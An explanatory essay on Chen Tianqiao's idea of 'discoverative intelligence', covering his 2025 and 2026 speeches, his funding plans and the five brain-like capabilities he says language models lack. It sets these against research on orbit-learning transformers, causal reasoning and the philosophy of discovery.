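# Chen Tianqiao's "discoverative intelligence" and its contrast with generative AI

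## Who Chen Tianqiao is and where he set out the idea

Discoverative intelligence (发现式智能) is Chen Tianqiao's name for artificial intelligence that finds out things nobody knew. Chen, a Chinese entrepreneur who funds brain research, introduced the term in a speech in San Francisco in October 2025. He argued that only a machine able to pose its own questions and test its own hypotheses should be called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his view, today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly rework what people already know. His company, Shanda Group, described the English word as "a play on the term 'generative'" in its press release for the speech, *Serial Entrepreneur Tianqiao Chen Presents Vision for “Discoverative” Intelligence at AIAS2025* (2025).

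Chen made his fortune in online games. He started Shanda in 1999, took its games business to the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2004 and was the richest person in China a year later, at 32, according to Caixin's *Gaming Tycoon Chen Tianqiao on His $1 Billion Bet* (2025). His official biography credits him with pioneering the "freemium" model, in which games are free and players pay for extras. He sold the games company between 2011 and 2016. Shanda Group is now an investment firm with holdings in shares, venture capital and property.

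In 2016 he and Chrissy Luo, Shanda's president, founded the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, which funds brain research and has a partnership with the California Institute of Technology. In 2023 Chen said Shanda would go "all in" on AI. The group has since incubated several companies, including MiroMind, which works on reasoning; EverMind, which works on long-term memory for AI; and Tanka, which makes office software for start-ups. Chen presented the newest, Apodex, in November 2026. It aims at scientific discovery and drug research.

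### How a large language model is made

A large language model starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and no knowledge. Its makers collect an enormous amount of text from books, web pages and computer code. During training, the program receives a stretch of this text with the continuation hidden and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

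An untrained model might give the token "Celsius" a 5% probability of following the words "At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees". The original text continues with "Celsius", so the training procedure calculates a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 3.0. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Later in training, the model might give "Celsius" 60%, for a penalty of about 0.5. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, then facts, and then a fair amount of reasoning, because the next word in a worked physics problem depends on the physics.

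The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. It is generative because it produces new text of the same kind as the text it learned from. Other generative models do the same with images or sound.

A model fresh from this stage only continues documents. If it is given a question, it may well continue with a second question. So the makers train it further on people's judgments. Raters compare, for example, two explanations of why pasta cooks slowly in the mountains, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The makers then train the model on tasks that a computer can check. The model might have to find the boiling point of water at a given air pressure, and write dozens of attempts. A program compares each final number with the right one, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct attempts.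 Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Any route to the right answer counts, including one that no human ever wrote down, so Chen's complaint about reworked knowledge fits this part of the training least well.

Finally, developers can connect the model to tools and let it run as an agent. If someone asks how long to cook pasta at a mountain hut, the agent can look up the air pressure there, run a calculation and use the result in its next step. People from Alibaba, Tencent, Kimi and Knowledge Atlas described the Chinese industry's direction in these terms when they shared a stage in January 2026. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) describes competition moving from chat to agents, and training moving towards verifiable rewards.

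About six weeks before Chen's speech, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expressed a similar dissatisfaction at a conference in Shanghai. He said that AI learns to predict words and labels that humans made, and that human experts then fine-tune it. On this view, most machine learning passes on existing knowledge. Sutton proposed that machines keep learning from experience, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), while Chen proposed in 2025 to copy certain features of the brain.

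### The speeches, essays and interviews

The idea is recent. When Chen spoke to his staff in late 2024 for Shanda's 25th anniversary, he did not discuss discovery. TMTPost published an English translation of the speech, shortened by the editors, as *The Success of Young AI Talents Defines My Success Again*. In it, Chen praised generative AI without reservation, as the start of an era even greater than the one in which he had founded his company. He set Shanda three practical questions: whether AI could take over business decisions, whether it could break people out of their "information cocoons", and whether it could help the old live more healthily and the young grow up happier. Two parts of his later thinking were already present, since Shanda was funding research on long-term memory for AI and Chen was betting on young researchers, whose success, he said, would be his own.

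The founding text is Chen's speech "The Intelligence That Can Discover". He gave it as the closing remarks of the first Symposium for AI Accelerated Science (AIAS), held on 27–28 October 2025, according to the Chen Institute's *Serial Entrepreneur Tianqiao Chen Presents Vision for Discoverative Intelligence at AIAS 2025*. His institute ran the event with the computing college of the University of California, Berkeley. TMTPost published the full speech in *Tianqiao Chen Unveils Vision of "Discoverative Intelligence" to Redefine AGI*, except for one sentence that breaks off in the middle.

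Chen began by arguing that the human body has barely changed since *Homo sapiens* appeared, but that people have kept evolving by other means, with weapons serving as claws, clothing as a second skin and cars as faster legs. Discovery and invention drive this external evolution, so he concluded that the ultimate value of AI lies in helping people discover the unknown, not in doing existing jobs faster or more cheaply. He then defined discoverative intelligence and described two paths to it. On the "scaling path", intelligence emerges from more parameters, data and computing power. On the "structure path", which he favours, engineers must first build in five brain-like capabilities, a design he calls Structured Temporal Intelligence (STI).

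Some of the best lines in the press release are missing from the speech as TMTPost printed it, including Chen's prediction that the next transforming algorithm will appear "in a notebook" and not in a data centre. Quotations from the two are therefore best kept separate. The release also carries endorsements, but they are for something milder than Chen's proposal, which was a machine that finds the problem itself. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, took discoverative intelligence to mean a combination of generative AI, mass experimentation and "human-guided creativity", which a scientist could support while thinking Chen's version unrealistic. John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, praised AI that speeds up and enhances discovery.

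In December 2025 Chen started a blog, ChenNative.ai. The announcement, PR Newswire's *From Discoverative AI to the Entropy of Tolerance* (2025), lists four essays. It describes the one on discoverative intelligence in a single line, as arguing that the endgame of AI is discovery and not generation. Two others concern management and the replacement of old systems. Only the fourth, "Genesis of Silicon", appears in full. In it, Chen compares AI to the God of Genesis, all-knowing and perfectly rational, and asks why such a being would spare humanity from the flood. He answers that it cannot produce surprise by itself. People like Noah supply it by acting where logic fails and by asking questions that a machine would find illogical. This seems to conflict with the speech two months earlier, in which Chen predicted that curiosity and the wish to explore would arise in machines spontaneously. If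 they did, it is hard to see why AI would still need people like Noah.

Caixin published its interview with Chen on 26 December 2025. Only a short opening and an AI-generated digest are available without a subscription. The digest is unreliable on dates. It places the October symposium in November and gives two launch dates, two years apart, for the institute's Spiking Intelligence Lab. Its account of Chen's views matches the speech and adds some detail. Chen wants AI that is "alive", meaning that it keeps thinking when nobody prompts it. The Spiking Intelligence Lab was to pursue this with spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as neurons in the brain do. It planned a first energy-efficient model for February 2026. Chen also expected AI to bring great inequality, and he named nuclear fusion and space exploration as the kind of field where AI should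 prove its worth.

A long interview followed in March 2026, and Olympus Lab, one of Chen's research ventures, has a mission page of its own.

Chen returned to the symposium on 5 November 2026 with a speech called "The World That Can Verify", about how anyone can tell whether a machine's discovery is correct. The fullest account is TMTPost's Chinese write-up, *陈天桥最新演讲* (2026) ("Chen Tianqiao's latest speech"), which the editors compiled from his script and which is not a transcript. It does not include the term "discoverative intelligence" or the list of five capabilities.

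He opened with software repair. In a public study, a model given one attempt per task succeeded about 16% of the time. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one correct repair for more than half of the tasks, but it could not reliably identify which one was correct. Apodex then ran a pilot on 21 real repair tasks. A weak model working alone succeeded 8% of the time. When a stronger model checked its work and pointed out faults, without writing any code, the weak model's success rate rose to 56%.

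That is a big jump from a very small test, and it may come from knowledge the strong model passes on when it points out faults. TMTPost gives no score for the strong model working alone to compare against. In a second, more informative experiment, a critic from the same model family as the solver lowered the final performance by about 12%, while a critic from a different family raised it by about 19%, perhaps because models in the same family miss the same errors. If the result holds up, the critic's independence explains part of the improvement, in addition to any extra knowledge it provides.

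Chen also argued from history that AI made its great advances in chess, Go, protein structure, competitive programming and mathematics, where people already had a good way of checking answers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could draw on a database of measured structures that scientists had been filling since 1971, and on a long-running series of blind tests. Drug research has no check as convenient. Chen noted that the cost of reading a genome fell roughly 100,000-fold over about twenty years, while the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years over the long run.

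Chen's emphasis shifted between 2025 and 2026, from what AI lacked inside the machine, such as memory and causal reasoning, to what it needed from outside, mostly laboratories, test suites and records of past experiments. The two positions are compatible, since his definition included correction by the world from the start. But a company could do everything he proposed in the second speech with ordinary language models and never build anything resembling a brain.

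### The billion dollars and the young researchers

In the 2025 speech, Chen promised to "invest over one billion US dollars in a dedicated compute cluster", a large set of linked computers for training and testing AI models. He said young scientists would use it to try out new memory mechanisms, causal architectures and theories of neural dynamics, not to compete on scale.

Other accounts are less precise. Shanda Group's press release opened by announcing "a $1 billion commitment to revolutionize artificial intelligence", then specified further down that more than $1 billion was for clusters, with priority for structural experiments. The Chen Institute published nearly the same release without the opening line. By December, the biography distributed by PR Newswire described the money as a commitment to "AI for Science", a much wider field that includes plenty of work unrelated to Chen's theory.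 Caixin's digest describes it as $1 billion of computing power for global AI research. The speech is the most exact of these sources and the closest to Chen's own words, so the safest reading is that he promised more than $1 billion for computing. Neither the speech nor the releases include a timetable or a figure for money already spent. The pledge is separate from the $1 billion with which Chen and Luo launched their institute's brain research in 2016.

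Chen had a separate plan for young researchers, but gave no figure for its funding. He called it the PI Incubator, after the principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers would get their own budget and a lab bearing their name on his platform, and would lead more junior colleagues, without waiting to graduate. He told the audience that "Scale is the path of giants" and that temporal structure was the opportunity for the young. He said research offices were already open in Silicon Valley, Tokyo, Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore, with Toronto and Europe to follow. He also planned a public benchmark for the five capabilities, on which scientists anywhere could compete.

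A year earlier, Chen had made his own staff a more concrete offer, promising that half the profits from every AI venture incubated at Shanda would go to the team and the other half back into research.

The pledge and the incubator do not appear in TMTPost's account of the November 2026 speech. In that account, Chen said Apodex had about 150 scientists and, at peak, the use of close to 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He did not say there whether the GPUs were part of the cluster he had promised to young people.

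## What Chen means by discovery

Chen combined three claims in his October 2025 speech. He said that the highest value of AI lies in discovery, that only a system able to discover deserves the name AGI, and that such a system needs a brain-like structure. The first is a claim about purpose, the second is a definition, and the third is a technical claim that engineers could prove wrong. None of these implies the others. A hospital director could agree that finding cures is the best thing AI could do, but still define AGI as a machine that can do any office job. Someone else could accept both the purpose and the definition, but expect a large enough ordinary language model to qualify.

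### Discovery as a continuation of evolution

Chen bases his case for discovery as the purpose on his view that inventions are an external form of evolution, which a machine that discovers would continue. His main evidence is the rise in average lifespan from the twenties to nearly eighty, a gap that he says is found in biology only between different species. He argues that the body cannot explain the rise, and mentions research suggesting that the brain has even shrunk since the Palaeolithic. In the text that TMTPost published, he calls discovery and invention "the main engine of human evolution".

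In biological terms, this is an analogy, because natural selection spreads inherited differences whose carriers leave more offspring, whereas the aeroplane spread because engineers designed it and airlines bought it. The comparison between species is also weaker than it looks. An average lifespan in the twenties mostly reflects high child mortality, and many people who survived childhood lived for decades more.

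Chen's underlying argument is plausible and doesn't need evolution. New knowledge has improved human life enormously, so a machine that produces it could do enormous good. But this doesn't put discovery above everything else. Vaccines lengthened lives only once people made them cheaply and gave them to nearly everyone. Chen ranks this "faster, cheaper, or more efficient" kind of work below discovery. Yet an AI that got existing vaccines to every child who lacks them might well save more lives in a decade than one that invented a new vaccine.

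Chen is also inconsistent about what is supposed to continue. In the speech, he says AGI exists to "continue humanity", and his best example is longer life. By December 2025, he was arguing that the mission is to extend human will, not human life, in an essay reproduced in full in *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen* (zhangxinyue, 2025). He also proposed building human memories and a functional equivalent of pain into a superintelligence, and said it would not matter if human flesh eventually failed to survive in space. Someone persuaded by the promise of longer life has no particular reason to accept this later goal.

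### The definition and its four tests

Under Chen's definition, a discovering system must do four things. It must pose problems as well as answer them, build testable theories about the world, and propose falsifiable hypotheses, meaning ones specific enough for an observation to show them wrong. It must also keep correcting its understanding through contact with the world and reflection on itself. Chen also wants it to "understand principles, not just predict results", which fits best with the requirement to build theories.

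Chen says that AI systems that have "discovered" molecules or structures have so far only done "extrapolation within a search space". They find new samples within an energy function or a statistical pattern that people already had. An energy function is a formula that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and stable arrangements have low energy. A program can try millions of arrangements and return a molecule that no chemist has ever seen, but it judges them by a formula that people supplied.

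This line is hard to draw in practice. The philosophers Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, discuss a system that worked on bin packing. The task is to pack items of different sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible, placing each item before knowing what comes next. One standard rule puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. Researchers had a language model write new rules as short pieces of code. A program ran each rule on test sequences and counted the bins, and the best rules went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, the system had a rule that nobody had considered before. It packs tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use.

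Duede and Friedman call this a discovery. By Chen's standard it looks like search, since people chose the problem and wrote the program that scored the results. But Newton's law of gravity is also in a search space, the space of short formulas, and a program could in principle find it there by chance. The cases differ in who decided what to look for and what would count as success. So Chen's definition depends mostly on whether a system poses the problem itself.

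### From planetary positions to a law of gravity

Suppose a system receives the positions of the planets at regular intervals and has to predict the next ones. It can do this very well by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along the curve, but its predictions pass none of the four tests, however accurate they are.

To *pose a problem*, the system would have to notice something that its task does not require it to explain. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its path is about 5.2 times as long, but it takes nearly twelve years to complete it. It therefore moves at less than half the Earth's speed. A system could fit each planet's ellipse separately without ever raising the question of why the outer planets are slower.

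*Building a testable theory.* The system might propose that the Sun pulls on every planet and that the pull weakens with the square of the distance. Newton's formula for the force is F = G·m₁·m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration towards the Sun, which depends only on the Sun's mass and the distance. The system can check this against its data by estimating acceleration from three successive positions. It adds the earliest and latest positions, subtracts twice the middle one, and divides by the square of the time step. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its acceleration should be 1/5.2², or about 1/27, of the Earth's, and the data give that figure. It would be about 1/5 if the pull weakened in simple proportion to distance, and about 1/141 if it weakened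 with the cube.

*Proposing a falsifiable hypothesis.* The system has no data on comets, but its theory predicts that a comet ten times as far from the Sun as the Earth should accelerate towards the Sun at a hundredth of the Earth's rate. If astronomers measure a tenth, the theory is wrong. The ellipse-fitter can't predict the comet's motion until it has data on a good part of the comet's path.

In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers kept Newton's law, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, but nobody found an unseen planet that explained it. In 1915, Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. A discovering system would have to work out whether such a discrepancy means that a planet is missing from the calculation or that the law needs revising.

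Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried the first part of this with real networks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions were almost perfect, with a score above 0.9999 out of 1. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used another program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. If the network had learned the law of gravity, that formula should have been Newton's. The search produced a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not include the distance from the Sun at all. The search method was able to find Newton's law, because it did so every time when the researchers repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses,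 velocities and relative positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got further by changing the design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions the network received. With 100, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, but the gravitational force only roughly. With only two, it encoded the force almost exactly.

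The ellipse version predicted better over long stretches. That supports Chen's distinction between predicting results and understanding principles, and Liu and colleagues similarly call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world. The force version would still fail Chen's tests, though. It never produced an explicit law, and the researchers relied heavily on prior knowledge. They found the force inside it because they knew to look for it, and they tried two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two.

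### Science models, liberal-arts models and the Einstein test

Chen put the contrast more simply in the long interview of March 2026. In his terms, a liberal-arts model produces convincing language, while a science model tests hypotheses. The difference matters most when the model is unsure. Asked why Uranus is not where it was predicted to be, a model built to convince can give a fluent explanation whether or not it has any grounds for one. A model built to test should treat its explanation as a guess, work out what else would have to be true, and check whether it is. This produces a claim that can be checked, though checking it may take a long time. Chen's labels are unfair to the liberal arts, since a historian who checks a letter against the archive is doing what he wants from the science model.

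Chen discounts high scores in Olympiads, the international competitions for school students, as wins in closed systems, where the problem is given, the rules are fixed and the examiners already have a solution. This is a fair objection to Olympiads as evidence of discovery, but it does not apply to research problems that nobody had solved before. By late 2026, AI had solved several famous ones.

In *To every IMO, IPhO, and IOI medalist*, a recruiting letter to winners in mathematics, physics and informatics, Chen invited them to solve what AI cannot and so teach it "that entire class of problem". He can consistently hire people for a talent while doubting the exam that revealed it. But in this scheme people would still be supplying the machine's knowledge, which is what he complains about in generative AI.

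Chen points to the "Einstein test" as a better exam, crediting it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported Hassabis's own version in February 2026. He would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. But Hassabis also complained that today's systems are not consistently good across all domains, so discovery is not his only concern. Under Chen's definition, a machine that did brilliant physics but failed at everyday planning might qualify as AGI, and most people would fall short of general intelligence because they never propose a theory.

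Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, also proposed checking whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Such a test has the advantage that the examiners know the answer. However, the 1911 cut-off leaves in much of Einstein's own groundwork. He had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and by 1911 he had predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. A machine that completed the work would have built a magnificent theory, but for a problem that Einstein had already posed. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what today's models train on.

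In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, used the same episode to argue that generative AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is rapidly mastering deduction (drawing consequences from axioms), but lacks abduction (inventing new explanations). Einstein had very little data that required general relativity, so better pattern-finding would not have produced it. This criticism is more useful than "extrapolation within a search space" because abduction is a specific step that researchers can try to build or test.

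### Is discovery observable?

Chen counts it as an advantage of his definition that discovery, unlike consciousness, is "an observable event". This is true of part of the definition, since anyone with a telescope can check whether a comet appears where a theory predicted. Understanding is harder to observe, because a system can predict orbits accurately whether or not it has learned the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues partly solve this by giving the system a new task where the law would help and checking whether it behaves as if it had the law. But they could judge the results only because they already knew the law. With a real discovery, there is no known answer to check against, so the judgment has to wait for further evidence.

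Experts may also take time to recognise a discovery. Duede and Friedman give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found that hand-washing reduced deadly fevers in a maternity ward. His colleagues ostracised him and, if asked, would have said he had discovered nothing.

Much human science would also fail Chen's tests. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed a repeating bit of "scruff" on the chart from a radio telescope. She kept collecting data and took it to Antony Hewish, who with others identified the source as a new kind of object, a pulsar. Bell Burnell had found a problem, but she had no theory. The team that found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, set out to fill a well-known gap in the fossil record and used existing theory to work out where to dig. Their find still counts as a discovery, though they posed no new problem.

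Duede and Friedman conclude that a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one that people have already identified, and that the discoverer need not understand the discovery. Their main opponent, the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, holds that a finding is a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. Her principle explains why the farmers who struck the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 did not make a scientific discovery. Duede and Friedman reply that the farmers did not succeed in revealing a gap, because they hit the figures by accident.

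That reply seems a little hasty. Bell Burnell's find was a success and not an accident partly because she knew what the chart normally looked like, but that modest competence is far less than Chen demands. Duede and Friedman have the better case on the narrower question of credit, because the bin-packing rule was new and it worked. Chen's definition makes more sense as a description of a machine that could carry on a whole science by itself. A system can make a discovery without being that machine, and Chen goes too far when he says that what existing systems find is "not discovery in the scientific sense".

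### Who asks the questions

Science as a whole passes all four tests, even though most scientists in most years do not. If a community can pass, so can a team of people and machines, and such a team is closer to what the symposium's guests endorsed. Jennifer Chayes's version includes generative AI and human guidance, but Chen's definition requires neither. Among the others Shanda Group quoted, Yannis Yortsos, the dean of engineering at the University of Southern California, praised AI as a tool or catalyst that speeds up discovery. Animashree Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) was closer to Chen, saying that AI must reach beyond its training data and that more data alone will not make this possible. But she proposed building in knowledge of physics, which would give the machine some of the principles Chen wants it to find. David Anderson, also of Caltech, spoke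 of moving from faster research to "discovery of the unknown", but what he praised was the funding and the plans to attract young researchers. He directs the Chens' neuroscience institute at Caltech and holds a chair named after them.

Chen is inconsistent about who should ask the questions. In the speech, he makes posing problems the machine's job, but in Tanka's *The Educational Mission in the AI Era*, an essay on his company's website, he gives it to people. He argues that machines will take over execution, while humans will choose beforehand what AI should do, which includes conceiving new questions, and bear the consequences afterward, since a machine cannot suffer from being wrong. He wants schools to stop training children as "Perfect Executors" and to teach them to choose and to take responsibility.

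Read charitably, the two texts describe different periods. Yicai's *The Melting of Systems* (2025), another of Chen's essays, divides the future into three stages. Companies first add AI to their old processes ("Enable"), then rebuild themselves around it ("Native"). In the last stage, "Awaken", AI becomes a "Discoverer" and a "Test-Setter", and people give up the "Right of Definition". Chen expects them to allow this because competitors will have no other way to find a winning move. In Tanka's *I Choose, I Shoulder, Therefore I Am*, he explicitly limits his argument to the "Native" stage, when AI is still a "super-tool". There he imagines an AI adviser telling Columbus to stay in port because it finds no way west in the data. An AI that cautious could hardly discover anything, but on this reading it belongs only to the middle stage.

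Posing a scientific problem is also different from choosing what matters. A machine could ask why the outer planets move slowly. Whether to spend money on astronomy or malaria is a choice about what matters, and people could keep that choice even if machines posed every problem in physics. Much of the education essay is about such choices, including what counts as beauty or a life worth living, and Chen says there that AI cannot replace them however intelligent it becomes.

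Neither reading makes all of Chen's claims consistent. In *The Melting of Systems*, an awakened AI questions its own objectives and begins to understand "what is right" better than people do, so even the choice of what matters may not stay with people. The Genesis essay, which PR Newswire carried nine days later, is set in the "Awaken" era, but people there still have to supply the questions that a machine would find illogical. This conflict matters for Chen's school reforms, because the two essays imply different roles for the children being taught.

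## The five capabilities Chen says language models lack

Chen's definition describes what a discovering machine would do, but not how to build one. Chen says supporters of the scaling path expect certain brain-like capabilities to appear as a result of scale, whereas his structure path treats those capabilities as causes that have to come first. He doesn't reject scale. In the October 2025 speech, he said, "Structure is the steering wheel; scale is the engine."

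Chen derives the five capabilities from the idea that the brain manages information over time, while a transformer fits a "snapshot" of the world. He says a system that operates over time must exist continuously, accumulate the past, understand cause and effect, predict the future and manage all of this. Together, these capabilities make up Structured Temporal Intelligence.

Whether today's AI lacks these capabilities depends on whether "AI" means a language model or an agent. A language model is a file of parameters, or weights, that normally stay fixed after training. An agent is the model plus a program that calls it repeatedly, saves its notes, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Chen mostly criticizes the model, but by late 2026 AI did its longer work through agents.

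### Continuous activity

The brain stays active at rest, and Chen thinks new ideas come from thoughts colliding in an idle mind. A transformer computes only when called, then stops, and its next run begins "from zero". He calls this "just a computation, not an existence", and argues that only a continuously updating system can make discoveries, because the world keeps changing.

He is right about the model. Mao (2026), in *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture*, likewise describes language models as stateless across sessions, meaning that nothing carries over unless it is in the next input. An agent gets around this by adding the result of each step to that input. For example, when an agent is looking for a fault in a telescope's software, the model proposes a test, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and proposes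 another test. Although the model stops after every step, the investigation can continue for days without anyone typing anything.

The stopping probably doesn't matter much, though discovery does need a record that survives the pause. An astronomer under anaesthetic loses hours of thought but can still return to her research, because her brain has kept what she knew. Even a spiking neural network, the brain-like kind that Chen's lab favours, usually advances in separate time steps on an ordinary chip.

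Chen's argument about idle thought is better. An agent normally works on its task and then stops, so nothing prompts it to go from a software fault to an odd pattern in last year's data. Engineers could schedule idle thought by running the model overnight on its own notes, with no question to answer. They wouldn't need to build spiking neurons to test whether this produces useful ideas.

### Memory that forgets

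Chen says that large models have only "short-term working memory", which disappears with the context (the text the model is currently processing). Taken literally, this is wrong, since the weights store an enormous amount of knowledge that persists across conversations. But the model can't add to that knowledge, much like a patient with a damaged hippocampus who can describe her childhood in detail but won't remember the doctor she met this morning.

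An AI agent in a laboratory can note that a certain reagent spoils after a week and retrieve the note when the reagent comes up again. But no single note can contain the feel for suspicious results that a chemist gets from thousands of experiments. Learning that would probably require changing the model's weights, and training on new material tends to damage the results of earlier training.

*AI进化* (2026) ("AI Evolution"), a promotional article about Chen's memory company EverMind, distinguishes three parts of an agent that can improve: its skills, the program around the model, and the model's weights. Deng Yafeng, who leads EverMind, expects long-term memory and continual learning to lead to systems that improve themselves. Changing the weights comes closest to what Chen admires in the brain, where learning alters the connections between neurons.

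This demand includes selective forgetting, which Chen says lets a system learn within limited parameters and form theories. A system with unlimited storage could keep every measured position of Jupiter, but one that can store only a few numbers has to keep a rule for calculating them. The orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this idea, because their network captured the gravitational force better from two past positions than from 100.

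In that case, though, the researchers chose what data the network received. A system that chose what data to discard would face a much harder problem, because something that looks like noise, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, may later refute the theory.

### Causal reasoning

According to Chen, language models represent causes only as patterns in language, so their performance "collapses" when the environment changes. A system that makes discoveries needs to represent how things work, because it has to predict cases nobody has described.

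The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung covers associations, such as how likely a storm is when a barometer's needle is low. The middle rung covers actions, such as how likely a storm is if someone pushes the needle down by hand. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | low needle) is high, but P(storm | do(low needle)) is no higher than usual, because the needle doesn't cause the weather. The top rung covers what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the barometer had been broken. Pearl argued that a system could not get past the lowest rung with passively collected data alone.

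Chen's criticism is close to Pearl's, and part of it now looks outdated. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that the causal abilities of models such as GPT-4 refute Pearl's criticism of AI. These abilities likely come in part from the large amount people have written about causes. Wu and Yu still see value in giving agents a causal inference engine, which works out the effects of actions from an explicit model of causes.

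The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues is better evidence for Chen, because their network had no text to draw on and got the forces wrong. But unlike an agent, it couldn't intervene. To test whether one line of code is causing a crash, an agent can change only that line and run the program again. The outcome doesn't depend on word statistics. This works well in software, where a trial may take seconds, but testing whether a gene causes a disease requires a laboratory.

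### A world model

Chen says the brain combines perception, memory, prediction and self-reflection in one representation, so a person can run "an experiment about the future" before acting. He grants that current AI can take in text, images and sound, but says it can't form a coherent "projection of reality".

Researchers have not settled what counts as a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose first author is Xinyuan Chen, not Chen Tianqiao, calls the concept one of the most actively debated in AI. It defines world models as internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment. By that definition, the network in which Liu and colleagues found the gravitational force plausibly has a small world model, but the case is weaker for the network that gave Vafa and colleagues nonsensical forces. Both networks were transformers,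 so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network has a world model.

Discovery may not need a single unified model. In principle, the equations of quantum physics cover every molecule, but solving them for a large one takes too much computing. Chemists therefore use approximate theories that need less computing, and biologists use even more abstract ones. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect a machine with limited computing power to end up with a similar collection of partial theories. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of neural networks. He and his colleagues also think that AI specialised in one field may be enough for most research, at least for now.

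### Self-monitoring and curiosity

Chen's fifth capability combines metacognition and intrinsic motivation, which can exist separately. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, including how uncertain it is. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to find something out without being told to. For example, if it rains on seven out of ten days when a forecasting program gives a 70% chance of rain, the program measures its own uncertainty well, but it has no curiosity.

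Chen's claim that language models lack metacognition is only partly true. Models trained on tasks with checkable answers often recheck a calculation, find a mistake and try another method. But they also make confident errors that they fail to notice. In the Apodex experiment Chen described in November 2026, a critic from the same model family as the solver made the final work worse.

Chen's claim that AI relies "mainly on external instructions" is better supported, although engineers have partial remedies. One old method rewards a learning system whenever it fails to predict what it sees next, which drives it towards the unfamiliar. A well-known flaw is that the system can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame.

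The company Induction Labs trained a model on experience it had found through its own exploration. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test of work in a terminal, where users control a computer by typing commands, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026). Self-directed exploration can therefore be useful, but people set up the exploration, and skill in a terminal falls far short of the ability to pose a new scientific question.

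For scientific questions, the evidence favours Chen. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent preprints. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists took part. The researchers concluded that the models are weak at proposing new directions and at rejecting what a field believes. Some scientists may have judged an idea harshly because it contradicted their own paper. Even so, this is the largest test of its kind, and it concerns the ability that matters most to Chen's definition. It doesn't show that the models are weak because they lack motivation.

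### Do agents answer the charge?

Agents address a good part of Chen's criticism. Running a language model in a loop with a folder of text files provides much of the continuity and memory that Chen says a transformer can't have, and tools let the system test causes by changing things.

An agent's notebook partly supports Chen's argument, because nobody produced it by adding parameters. If Chen means only that engineers must design some of the parts, he is right, and much of the industry already works that way. But he seems to mean more. In the Chen Institute's announcement of the speech, he calls for "time-aware structure", and in the speech he describes a loop in which each capability feeds the others. An agent's notes don't normally change the model that reads them, so the loop is incomplete. A brain differs in this respect, but Chen still has to show that the difference matters for discovery.

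The speech contains no algorithm, equation or experiment showing this. Chen says that a system managing information over time must have the five capabilities "by logic", but that doesn't follow. An aircraft's autopilot manages information over time, using a record of recent readings and a simple model of the aircraft, but it has no curiosity. Systems built on transformers had also solved famous mathematical problems by late 2026. Chen could reply that people posed those problems, but then the five capabilities would be necessary only for posing them.

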